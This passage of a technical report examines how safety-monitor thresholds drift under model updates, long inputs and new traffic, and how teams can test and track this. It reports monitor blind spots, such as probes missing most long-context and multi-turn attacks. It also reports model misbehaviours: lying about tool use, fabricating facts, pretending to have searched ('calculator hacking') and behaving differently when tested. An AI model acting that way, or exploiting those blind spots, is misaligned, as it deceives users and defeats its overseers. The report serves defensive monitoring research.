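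At the 1% target, ten of the 18 cases failed closed, meaning the FPR at least doubled. Detection rose in all ten, as it does in the normal example when harmful scores move up with harmless ones. One case, the update of Mistral 7B Instruct, failed open. Detection halved, but a team watching its review queue would have thought the monitor had improved, because false alarms almost disappeared. The AUROC moved only from 0.978 to 0.973.

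The large multiples shrink at the 5% target, as they did in the normal example. But the Mistral probe still flagged about a quarter of harmless prompts, 5.2 times the target.

### Why the two phases can't be compared

In the study's first phase, eight of nine cases failed closed. In the second, two of nine failed closed, one failed open, and six stayed within a factor of two. These results alone don't establish that going from a base model to an instruct model makes thresholds fail, or that updating an instruct model mostly doesn't.

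Shire and Kim warn against this, because several other things changed between the phases. In the first, both models received the bare prompt. In the second, instruct models received it in their usual chat format, and the probe averaged activations over the user's message only. The updates were chosen by a rule fixed in advance in the second phase but not in the first. Three of the second-phase updates, including both that failed closed, also changed the text placed around the prompt.

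How the probe reads the prompt matters. When Shire and Kim had it read the activations at the last position of the formatted prompt, no second-phase case failed closed. The Llama 3 instruct update, which had more than doubled the FPR, now failed open, as did the Qwen instruct update, which had left the FPR unchanged. But they also reselected the probe's layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reading position.

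Shire and Kim describe an anonymous paper, made public in October 2026, that held thresholds at a 5% target on two other model families. It found that updates to an already fine-tuned model moved the thresholds less than updates to a base model did. This makes the pattern more plausible, but a team should still check updates that look minor.

A short calibration record makes moderate drift hard to distinguish from chance. Even before an update, a threshold set on 1,000 prompts rarely hits a 1% target exactly, so Shire and Kim tested whether the updated model missed the target by more than the old one did. In the first phase, on the first dataset, the test detected damage in only two of the seven updates at the 1% target (Mistral and Gemma 2), but in six at the 5% target. Shire and Kim don't know what causes this difference. A 5% threshold varies less because more prompts fall above it, but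 they report that this doesn't account for the difference.

### Shift and stretch

An update could raise the FPR by pushing a few odd prompts over the threshold, or by moving the whole distribution of harmless scores. Shire and Kim separate these possibilities with a two-moment model, which uses only the mean and standard deviation of the scores. It takes each harmless prompt's old score s and computes

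s̃ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities after it. The model's estimate of the new FPR is the share of s̃ values at or above the old threshold. This is the same calculation as at the start of the section, but it doesn't assume normality because the scores keep the shape of their old distribution.

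In the second phase, Shire and Kim checked the model on 63 combinations of seven layers and nine updates. It matched the change in the FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of them. The FPR barely moved in many combinations, so the 22 where it did move are a harder test. The model matched 17 of these, while a simpler model that allowed for the shift in the mean but ignored the change in spread matched nine. The gap was larger in the first phase, where the model matched 86% of the combinations that moved and the simpler model matched 27%.

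So most of the damage comes from the whole distribution of harmless scores shifting and widening, and the widening is too important to ignore. This is also why moving the threshold can repair the FPR, as a later section describes. The two-moment model cannot forecast the damage because it needs the new scores of the same prompts whose FPR it reproduces. Its match rate also fell to 66% of cases when Shire and Kim artificially shifted all the scores by a fixed amount. All the misses came from downward shifts, which leave few harmless prompts above the threshold to count.

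The kind of data used to fine-tune a model seems to matter more than the length of training. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base Mistral model on general instructions (Alpaca) and, separately, on safety data (PKU-SafeRLHF). After 25 training steps, the FPR in the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. Training for 100 or 400 steps did less damage than training for 25. They suggest, as an interpretation, that safety training moves harmless prompts toward the harmful side of the probe's scale. Each fine-tuned version comes from a single training run on one model, so the pattern needs more testing before it can be treated as general.

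### Longer inputs and longer conversations

The form of the input can change even if the users and the model do not. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They set thresholds on short prompts to minimise a weighted average of error rates that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks. They then tested the probes on harmless prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), made by attaching whole code repositories to a request, and on long attacks built in a similar way.

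Prompt length affects a probe's accuracy because the probe scores every token and combines the scores into one. If it takes the average, a 50-token harmful request makes up less than 0.01% of the tokens averaged in a 900,000-token prompt. If it takes the maximum, every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm, as does every extra step in an agent's task. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering an alarm, a 1,000-token prompt triggers one 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

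Both kinds of failure appeared in the tests:

| Classifier | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
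| Maximum over tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% | 20.9% |
| Highest average in a ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight most, but it still missed 88% of attacks on long inputs. The error rates alone don't show whether a lower threshold would have fixed these averaging probes or whether the long context had also stopped them from scoring attacks higher than harmless inputs.

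Two changes reduced the probe's errors on long inputs. Training the attention probe on long inputs cut its miss rate to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. Changing how the probe combines scores did nearly as well without long training data. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a short harmful passage isn't diluted and a single odd token has less influence. A design found by an automated search did about as well. The researchers also tried sending the prompts on which the probe was least certain, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than the probe or Flash alone.

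The selected probe did worse on conversations with several turns. It missed 26% of attacks that built up over a conversation, three times its miss rate on short attacks. The training data included only 41 such multi-turn attacks. One linear probe that took the highest running average missed only 5% of multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security that were written to resemble attacks. It flagged only 17% of short harmless security questions.

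Wide error bars limit what we can conclude from these comparisons. The difference between missing 99% and 3% of long attacks is far too large to be chance, but the order of the best probes is uncertain. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their training runs, the selected probe beat the one from the automated search 51% of the time, and most combinations of probe and language model had overlapping intervals. The multi-turn tests seem to have especially little data. Every published false-alarm rate on harmless conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the set held 61 of them. The selected probe's rate of 11.5% would then be seven conversations, with a Wilson interval from 6% to 22%.

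### Where thresholds held

Thresholds held best on new data from the same source. MTK's FPR on unused Dolly prompts stayed near its 5% target. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) gives a more detailed example from outside safety monitoring. Its probe flags places where a language model may be reciting its training text, and the researchers set its threshold to flag 10% of positions in the Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

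| Text | Share of positions on which the probe fired |
|---|---|
| Unused text from the Pile | 10.1% |
| Text with many names | 10.7% |
| Passages of 600 tokens | 11.3% |
| Chat instructions | 12.7% |
| School mathematics | 5.7% |
| Answers with many numbers | 3.8% |

Each figure covers at least 29,000 positions. The rate stayed close to its target on most kinds of prose but fell well below it on mathematics and on answers full of numbers. The same threshold was therefore slightly too loose for some inputs and much too strict for others.

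Some model updates also changed the FPR only modestly at the 1% target. Between the instruct versions of Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B it rose by 3%, although at the 5% target it fell by 30%. The four later training steps of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, which adjust a model that has already learned to follow instructions, changed the FPR by between −22% and +6%. Shire and Kim also count the threshold as holding when Qwen2.5 is updated from base to instruct, but only because they allow the FPR to change by up to a factor of two. It rose by 58%, which would matter to a team with only enough reviewers for the original rate.

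A threshold can also keep working on typical harmless prompts but fail on a particular kind. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the FPR on the main test set was 1.2 times its old value. But on XSTest, a set of safe prompts worded to sound dangerous, such as questions about how to kill a computer process, the probe raised more than twice as many false alarms as before.

A low false-positive rate can mean that the detector isn't working. Tehabsim and colleagues found that only HiddenDetect on Mistral stayed under its false-positive target on both sets of real prompts, and it caught 3.7% of attacks.

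Whether a threshold held depended on how far the harmless scores moved relative to their spread, which is hard to predict from the obvious descriptions of a change. The Mistral 7B Instruct update that failed open changed two settings that govern how the model handles long text. The matching update of the base model changed the same two settings, but there the FPR stayed at 1.01 times its old value. Overall similarity between models is also a poor predictor. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had nearly identical internal activations by a standard measure, at least 0.99 out of 1 in every layer tested, yet the FPR tripled. The effect of new inputs is just as hard to judge by eye. When only the user tasks changed, the false alarm rate of Gao's AgentDojo monitors rose to roughly twice the 10% limit.

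## Testing before launch whether a setting will transfer

A common way to check a fitted number is to split the record at random, fit on one half and test on the other. This can't show how the number will behave under new conditions, because both halves contain the same mix of old ones. Suppose again that a monitor flags 0.5% of ordinary chat and 5.5% of programming questions, and that programming makes up a tenth of the record. Each random half will have an FPR of 1%, apart from sampling error, even if half the users at launch are programmers. Splitting the same prompts into chat and programming shows the elevenfold difference.

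### Fitting on wet years and testing on dry ones

Hydrologists have worked on this problem for decades. Their rainfall-runoff models calculate a river's flow from rainfall and evaporation, using a few parameters fitted to past measurements. Water planners apply these models to climates that may be much drier than the years used for fitting. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed testing a model in situations as close as possible to its intended use. For a changing climate, he proposed the differential split-sample test, in which planners who expect drier conditions fit the model to wet years and test it on dry ones, or do the reverse if they expect wetter conditions.

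Li, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *The transferability of hydrological models under nonstationary climatic conditions*, ran this test on 30 Australian river catchments with at least 60 years of data. In each catchment they picked two wet and two dry periods of at least five years, fitted two models to each period and tested them on the other three. The table gives the median error in the water balance.

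| Fitted on | Tested on | SIMHYD model | DWBM model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry years | Dry years | 20% | 22% |
| Wet years | Dry years | 28% | 33% |
| Wet years | Wet years | 13% | 18% |
| Dry years | Wet years | 19% | 20% |

The fair comparison for a transferred setting is a setting fitted under the test conditions. SIMHYD fitted on dry years has errors of 20% in dry periods and 19% in wet ones. These similar errors hide a loss from transfer, because wet years are easier to model. The same model fitted on wet years has an error of only 13% in wet periods.

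Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, built this comparison into their measure of loss:

loss = (error with transferred parameters / error with parameters fitted on the test period) − 1

One study fitted three hydrological models to 216 catchments in south-east Australia. It moved a ten-year window forward one year at a time, rather than choosing wet and dry periods in advance. It fitted each model on every window and tested it on every other window that didn't overlap with that one, which gave up to 156 tests per catchment.

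When the fitting and test periods had similar rainfall, the median loss was 18–20%, part of which is expected whenever a model is tested on data not used for fitting. When the fitting period had 15% more rain than the test period, the median loss rose to about 30% for two models and 40% for the third. The loss was smaller when parameters fitted to dry periods were tested on wet ones. Differences in temperature and potential evaporation had no comparable effect.

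Individual rivers differed widely. On the Rose River, the loss stayed about the same whatever the difference in rainfall, while on Pranjip Creek it depended heavily on that difference. Coron and colleagues found no characteristic of the catchments or their climates that explained which had large losses.

It is also hard to guess which kind of change will most reduce a model's performance. In *Crash tests for a standardized evaluation of hydrological models*, Andréassian, Perrin and colleagues (2009) report tests of one model on 600 French catchments. They use an efficiency score on which 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. The median score was 0.80 on another period, 0.79 on another period with a contrasting climate, and 0.55 with parameters from another river basin. The lower quartile fell further, from 0.69 for another period to 0.17 for another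 basin. Testing only the change of climate would have made the model look robust.

A model that fails the test with one setting may pass with another. Fowler, Peel and colleagues, in *Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions*, tested five model designs in 86 catchments, searching for parameters that worked in both dry and non-dry periods. By the looser of their two standards, 282 of the 430 combinations of design and catchment had failed the differential test, but 155 of those had parameters that would have passed. The search used data from both periods, so it doesn't show that anyone could have found those parameters from one period alone. If a probe fails on a new group of users, this result suggests retraining it on both the original and new groups before abandoning the design.

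### The same test for a monitor

A team can apply the test to an alarm threshold as follows:

1. Divide the harmless prompts by something likely to change at launch, such as user group, language, date or model version. Keep related prompts together, as METR did with its task families.
2. Fit the threshold on one group, using the same rule as for the launch.
3. Apply it unchanged to each of the other groups and record the FPR, along with the TPR if there are enough harmful cases.
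4. Fit a threshold on each test group as well, and measure its FPR and TPR on fresh prompts from that group for comparison.
5. Repeat with each group as the fitting group, using the same number of prompts each time.
6. Report the whole table, the worst result and the spread.

In an invented example, scores for harmless prompts are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ordinary English chat, mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 for programming, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3 for other languages. Harmful prompts score around 3 in every group, with a standard deviation of 1. Each threshold gives an FPR of exactly 1% on the prompts used to fit it.

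| Fitted on | Threshold | FPR, chat | FPR, programming | FPR, other languages | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.33 | 1.0% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 75% |
| Programming | 2.83 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 57% |
| Other languages | 3.02 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 49% |
| All three equally | 2.78 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 59% |

The worst false-alarm rate is 3.7%, from using the chat threshold on other languages. Using the other-languages threshold on chat produces almost no false alarms, but the monitor then catches only half the attacks when it could have caught three-quarters, so the team should record both the false-alarm rate and the share of attacks caught. The pooled threshold meets the 1% false-alarm target overall, and a random split would confirm this, but speakers of other languages get five or six times as many false alarms as English chat users.

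If the team wants every group to stay within 1%, it can use the highest of the three thresholds and accept the lower detection rate. It could also set a separate threshold for each group if it has enough prompts and can tell at launch which group a prompt belongs to.

The worst measured rate depends partly on luck, especially with many small groups. With ten groups of 100 harmless prompts and a true FPR of 1% in all of them, there is a 56% chance that at least one group has a measured rate of 3% or more. The team should publish the counts with an interval for each group, and retest the worst group on new prompts before concluding that it differs from the others. With ten groups, 99.5% intervals keep the chance that at least one interval misses its group's true rate to about 5%.

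The team's 200 prompts would make five groups of 40, which are too small to certify a threshold at a 5% limit with the order-statistic rule, let alone 1%. The team could run the test at 10%, but false alarms usually increase by a larger factor at stricter targets, so the result would probably understate the problem. It can also compare the mean and spread of scores between groups, since changes in these explained most of the damage in Shire and Kim's study of model updates. With 40 prompts per group, the difference between two means has a standard error of about 0.22 standard deviations. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations, enough to raise the FPR from 1% to 3.4%, is a little over twice that standard error.

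Model versions are easier to compare because the team can run the same 200 prompts through each one, which removes the chance differences between two samples of prompts. The team could fit the threshold on the second most recent version and test it on the most recent one to get some idea of what the next update might do.

To split a record by date, the team has to decide where to cut it. Guilpart, Espanmanesh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining split-sample testing and hidden Markov modelling to assess the robustness of hydrological models*, point out that common tests for a change find only one break, which leaves two periods to compare. They instead fitted a hidden Markov model to yearly flows in the Senegal River basin. The model assumes that each year is in one of a few unobserved states, such as dry, normal or wet, each with its own distribution of flows, and that the state can change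 from year to year. The fitted model labels every year, which can yield several contrasting periods. A company with months of dated logs could label weeks in the same way, but 200 prompts collected before launch can't be used for this.

The differential test covers only contrasts in the record. Splitting Dolly prompts by topic can't show how real users' prompts will score, and splitting an English record can't show what happens in Japanese. Klemeš considered passing all such tests necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate. Some hydrologists use the results to set limits on when a model should be used. Fowler and colleagues cite a study of 61 Australian catchments in which models generally remained acceptable if rainfall was no more than 15% below or 20% above its level in the fitting period. A team could similarly state which languages, prompt lengths and model versions its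 test covered.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

If the record lacks the conditions expected at launch, the team needs a record that is closer to them. A company replacing a model already has one, in its users' conversations with the old model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses these conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The method, which OpenAI published in June 2026 as Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

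1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, have a language model grade the replies, and use the measured rates as forecasts.
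5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions. The researchers removed identifying details and included only conversations from users who allowed their data to be used to improve models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about using tools.

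OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures errors as ratios, so forecasts of twice the actual rate and half of it both have an error of 2. The median error was 1.5, which would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000 if the actual rate were 10. In a comparison across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the mean error was 1.75. The next table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, including the best and the worst, in cases per 100,000 replies.

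| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted a large decrease when the behavior actually became much more common, and a company that relied on it would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

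### Comparisons with simpler forecasts

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing evaluation on "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. When the actual rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). The Wilson intervals are 67–99% and 29–77%, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

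The two methods differed in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of these concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any of the challenging prompts, so the evaluation predicted no change and was counted as wrong. These three errors show a weakness of tests that every model passes, but they aren't evidence that the evaluation predicted changes in the wrong direction. Including smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

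A simpler forecast assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, but no better on the study's overall measure. The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. This split is less informative than it looks, because selecting behaviours that changed a lot guarantees that the no-change forecast has a large error, and because nobody knows before release which behaviours those will be.

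Williams and colleagues registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. After release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The original forecasts beat those from the challenging prompts, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.13). The revised forecasts beat them more clearly (p = 0.006), but p rose to 0.047 when the researchers corrected errors they found after seeing the outcomes. They don't treat the corrected result as confirmation.

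### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the conversations have changed or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. If F is the original forecast, R the rate in this second replay and A the actual rate, then

F/A = (F/R) × (R/A)

The first ratio compares old conversations with new ones in the same simulation. The second compares the simulation with the real service on the new conversations. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the simulation's main flaw was that it used a different procedure to generate replies, which they have since fixed.

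Web searches and files are harder to reproduce because they may have changed since the original conversation. For coding agents, which can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. When a third model compared a real run with a simulated one and had to identify the real one, it picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra information, the third model made this mistake only 11.6% of the time.

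Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested, which matters if models behave better in tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and 99–100% of conventional evaluations.

The team could use the same replay to calibrate its monitor. Running recent prompts through the new model gives fresh activations, and 299 independent harmless prompts would be enough to certify a threshold at a 1% limit. But the study forecast rates of misbehaviour, so it doesn't show how well a threshold fitted this way would hold.

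### Public data in place of recent traffic

A team launching its first assistant has no past conversations of its own, and outside auditors can't see a company's private ones. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The mean error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of about 24 or 4 in 100,000. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

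In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models by adding o3 and GPT-5. They found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from very rare ones, but not to tell whether a particular problem's rate has doubled.

The errors for six behaviours connected with agents and tools, such as fabricating facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task, were on average about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. WildChat contains few conversations of this kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat differs from recent traffic in its age, its users and its lack of tool use, so the comparison can't show how much each difference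 reduced accuracy.

Outside auditors also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to judge behaviours such as deception. In the three-model study, the mean error on these behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when the reasoning was hidden, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

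### New behaviour by users, and rare failures

Users may respond to a new model in ways that don't appear in old conversations. If it gives better medical answers, people may start bringing it more serious problems. The simulation generates only one reply, so it misses changes in what the user says next. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Flaws in the simulation also contributed more to the largest errors than changes in the conversations did. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products, and the researchers warn against applying this result to a model with substantially new abilities.

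Replaying recent traffic may help with gradual changes. Rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to the models' instructions explain some unknown part of this variation, but the variation is still a reason to replay the latest conversations rather than a sample from the past several months.

Past conversations, whatever their dates, can't include uses that don't exist yet, such as those created by a new tool. The sample also left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover them even if nothing changes. A team could apply the differential test by forecasting from one group's conversations and checking the result against another's.

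Rare failures need a different approach because a sample may contain none. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages would be absent from about 90% of samples of a million. Sheahan and Carroll put the lowest rate they could measure with 100,000 WildChat conversations at 0.001%, which is one observed case. However, if a sample of that size contains no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003%.

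The search for untracked misbehaviour has the same limit. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, even though the old conversations contained no examples. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

Grader errors are easy to overlook because the same graders measure both the forecast and the outcome. If a grader misses half of the harmful replies both before and after release, the predicted and observed rates can match even though both are half the true rate. As with any LLM judge, correcting this requires human labels, in this case for replies from both the simulation and the real service.

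## Detecting that deployment has left the calibrated regime

A test before launch covers only the changes the team thought to try. After launch, the team has to find out whether deployment is still within the calibrated regime, usually with very few labels.

Suppose a monitor has a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 1%, and 1% of prompts are harmful. The monitor then flags 1.7% of traffic. One week, it flags 2.7%. The FPR may have doubled, or the share of harmful prompts may have risen to 2.3% while the monitor's TPR and FPR stayed the same. Reviewing the alarms would distinguish these cases, because about 27% of alarms would be genuine in the first and 64% in the second, compared with 43% before the change.

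We therefore need different data to answer each of three separate questions: whether the data have changed, whether the fitted threshold is now wrong, and whether harm has increased.

| Question | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Has the data changed? | Scores or activations from the calibration record, and unlabelled traffic |
| Has the threshold gone wrong? | Harmless prompts that resemble current use for the FPR, and harmful ones for the TPR |
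| Has harm increased? | Human labels on a random sample of current outputs |

A new assistant can give more harmful answers to the same prompts, and a monitor that reads only prompts would not detect the change. Many deployed systems have no plan to answer any of the three questions. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

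### Comparing scores and activations

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of scores. For each sample, let F(x) be the share of cases that score x or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

If both samples come from the same distribution, D exceeds about 1.36√(1/n + 1/m) in 5% of comparisons, where n and m are the sample sizes. For two windows of 100 scores, this critical value is about 0.19.

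The test is weak at detecting changes in the tail, where alarm thresholds lie. Suppose the FPR rises from 1% to 5% because a few more harmless prompts score very high, while the rest of the distribution stays the same. The curves then differ by at most 0.04, and the critical value falls that low only when each window has about 2,300 scores. By contrast, moving every score up by half a standard deviation produces a gap of about 0.20, although it raises the FPR only to 3.4%.

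Counting alarms works much better if the team knows that the prompts are harmless. If it treated four or more alarms on 100 such prompts as a warning, it would get that warning 74% of the time at a true FPR of 5%, and 2% of the time at 1%. For unlabelled data, Dolin and colleagues prefer the Anderson–Darling test when shifts in rare events matter, because it detects differences in the tails better than the KS test does.

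The prompts can also change while the distribution of scores stays the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares activations or embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text inside a model. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a measure of how similar two cases are. A common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 for distant ones. Then

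MMD² = (average k within the old sample) + (average k within the new sample) − 2 × (average k between the samples)

If nothing has changed, new cases resemble old ones as much as they resemble each other, and MMD² is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample but 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.2. To see how large a value chance could produce, the team can pool the cases, split them at random a thousand times and calculate MMD² for each split. An observed value above 95% of these is evidence of a change. But the change may be unrelated to harm or to the direction in which the probe reads the activations.

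### The cost of looking every week

A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single run. If the team runs the test every week and the weekly results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Comparing every week with the same reference window makes the results correlated, which would probably lower this figure, but to nowhere near 5%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show the effect in a simulation. They calculated an ordinary lower bound on a rate, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. At any sample size fixed in advance, it was wrong about that often. When they recalculated it as data arrived, it had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of the streams.

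The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate among the tests. With 52 weekly KS tests, each would run at a level of about 0.1%, and the critical value for windows of 100 would rise from 0.19 to 0.28, making an already insensitive test even less sensitive. If monitoring has no planned end, the team has to divide the 5% among infinitely many tests, so the later ones get almost none of it.

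Small windows can also make drift detectors unreliable. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), examined the false alarms of five common detectors under continuous monitoring. They included KS, MMD and the population stability index (PSI), which sorts scores into bins and adds up (a − b) ln(a/b), where a and b are a bin's new and old shares. PSI raised frequent false alarms in small batches but became much more stable above about 200 cases. KS, MMD and a related detector fluctuated at all batch sizes, though they were more reliable than PSI when data were scarce. The Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms but often caused the detectors to miss real changes.

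The population stability index (PSI) can improve by chance, because a small window can give a high value even when the distribution hasn't changed. With ten equally filled bins, two windows of 100 cases from the same distribution give a PSI above 0.2, a common alert level, about 35% of the time. With two windows of 200, this happens about 2% of the time.

### Betting that the rate has changed

A betting test lets the team look after every case without using up an error allowance. The team starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis, here that the FPR is still at most 1%. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the update:

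W_t = W_{t−1} × S_t(X_t)

The team must choose the payoff S_t before seeing the new case X_t. Under the null hypothesis that nothing has changed, the expected payoff given everything seen so far must be at most 1, so the team can't expect to gain.

To bet that the FPR has risen to 5%, the team can multiply its wealth by 0.05/0.01 = 5 whenever a harmless prompt triggers an alarm, and by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96 whenever one doesn't. At a true rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1, and at lower rates it is less than 1. Three alarms in the first 40 harmless prompts would raise its wealth to about 27.

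The team raises a warning when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. Ville's inequality guarantees that, under the null hypothesis,

P(W_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the team stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 20. If it reached 20 more than 5% of the time, its average wealth would exceed 1, which no stopping rule can achieve when every bet is fair or unfavourable. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces the result to Ville's theorem about gamblers' ruin, according to which a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning the casino's entire capital.

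An e-process extends the idea to null hypotheses that contain many distributions. *Betting on Bets* (2026) defines it as a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the team stops, under every distribution in the null hypothesis. A team can build one by playing a separate game against each distribution and keeping the lowest wealth. The alarm level is still 1/α.

If the FPR is 5%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.041 per harmless prompt, so the test typically takes 70 to 100 prompts to reach 20. But if the rate has only doubled to 2%, the logarithm falls on average, so the wealth from the bet on 5% typically shrinks. A bet on 2% would reach 20 after roughly 800 prompts. The team can divide its initial stake among several bets and add up their wealth, and the guarantee still holds.

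The guarantee makes the test slow to detect a change that comes late. After 1,000 harmless prompts at the old rate, the wealth from the bet on 5% will typically have fallen below a billionth, and it must recover from there before the test can raise a warning. The team can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every case and reacting to the first one that crosses its threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a classical result that the average time to a false alarm under this scheme is at least 1/α cases. With an α of 5%, the guaranteed average is therefore only 20 cases. To guarantee an average of at least 100,000, the team must set the threshold at 100,000 instead of 20, and the wealth takes almost four times as long to reach it after a change to 5%.

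A team that knows how long it will monitor can use an alarm threshold lower than 1/α. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that 1/α is stricter than necessary over a limited period. The team can stop early with the lower threshold, but the false-alarm rate may exceed α if monitoring continues past the planned end.

### Conformal test martingales

The bet on alarms needs prompts known to be harmless. A conformal test martingale instead tests whether a stream of cases is still exchangeable, so it can use unlabelled traffic. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) explains it as gambling against the ranks of new cases. Each new score gets a conformal p-value, for instance the share of scores so far, including itself, that are at least as high. If the stream is exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

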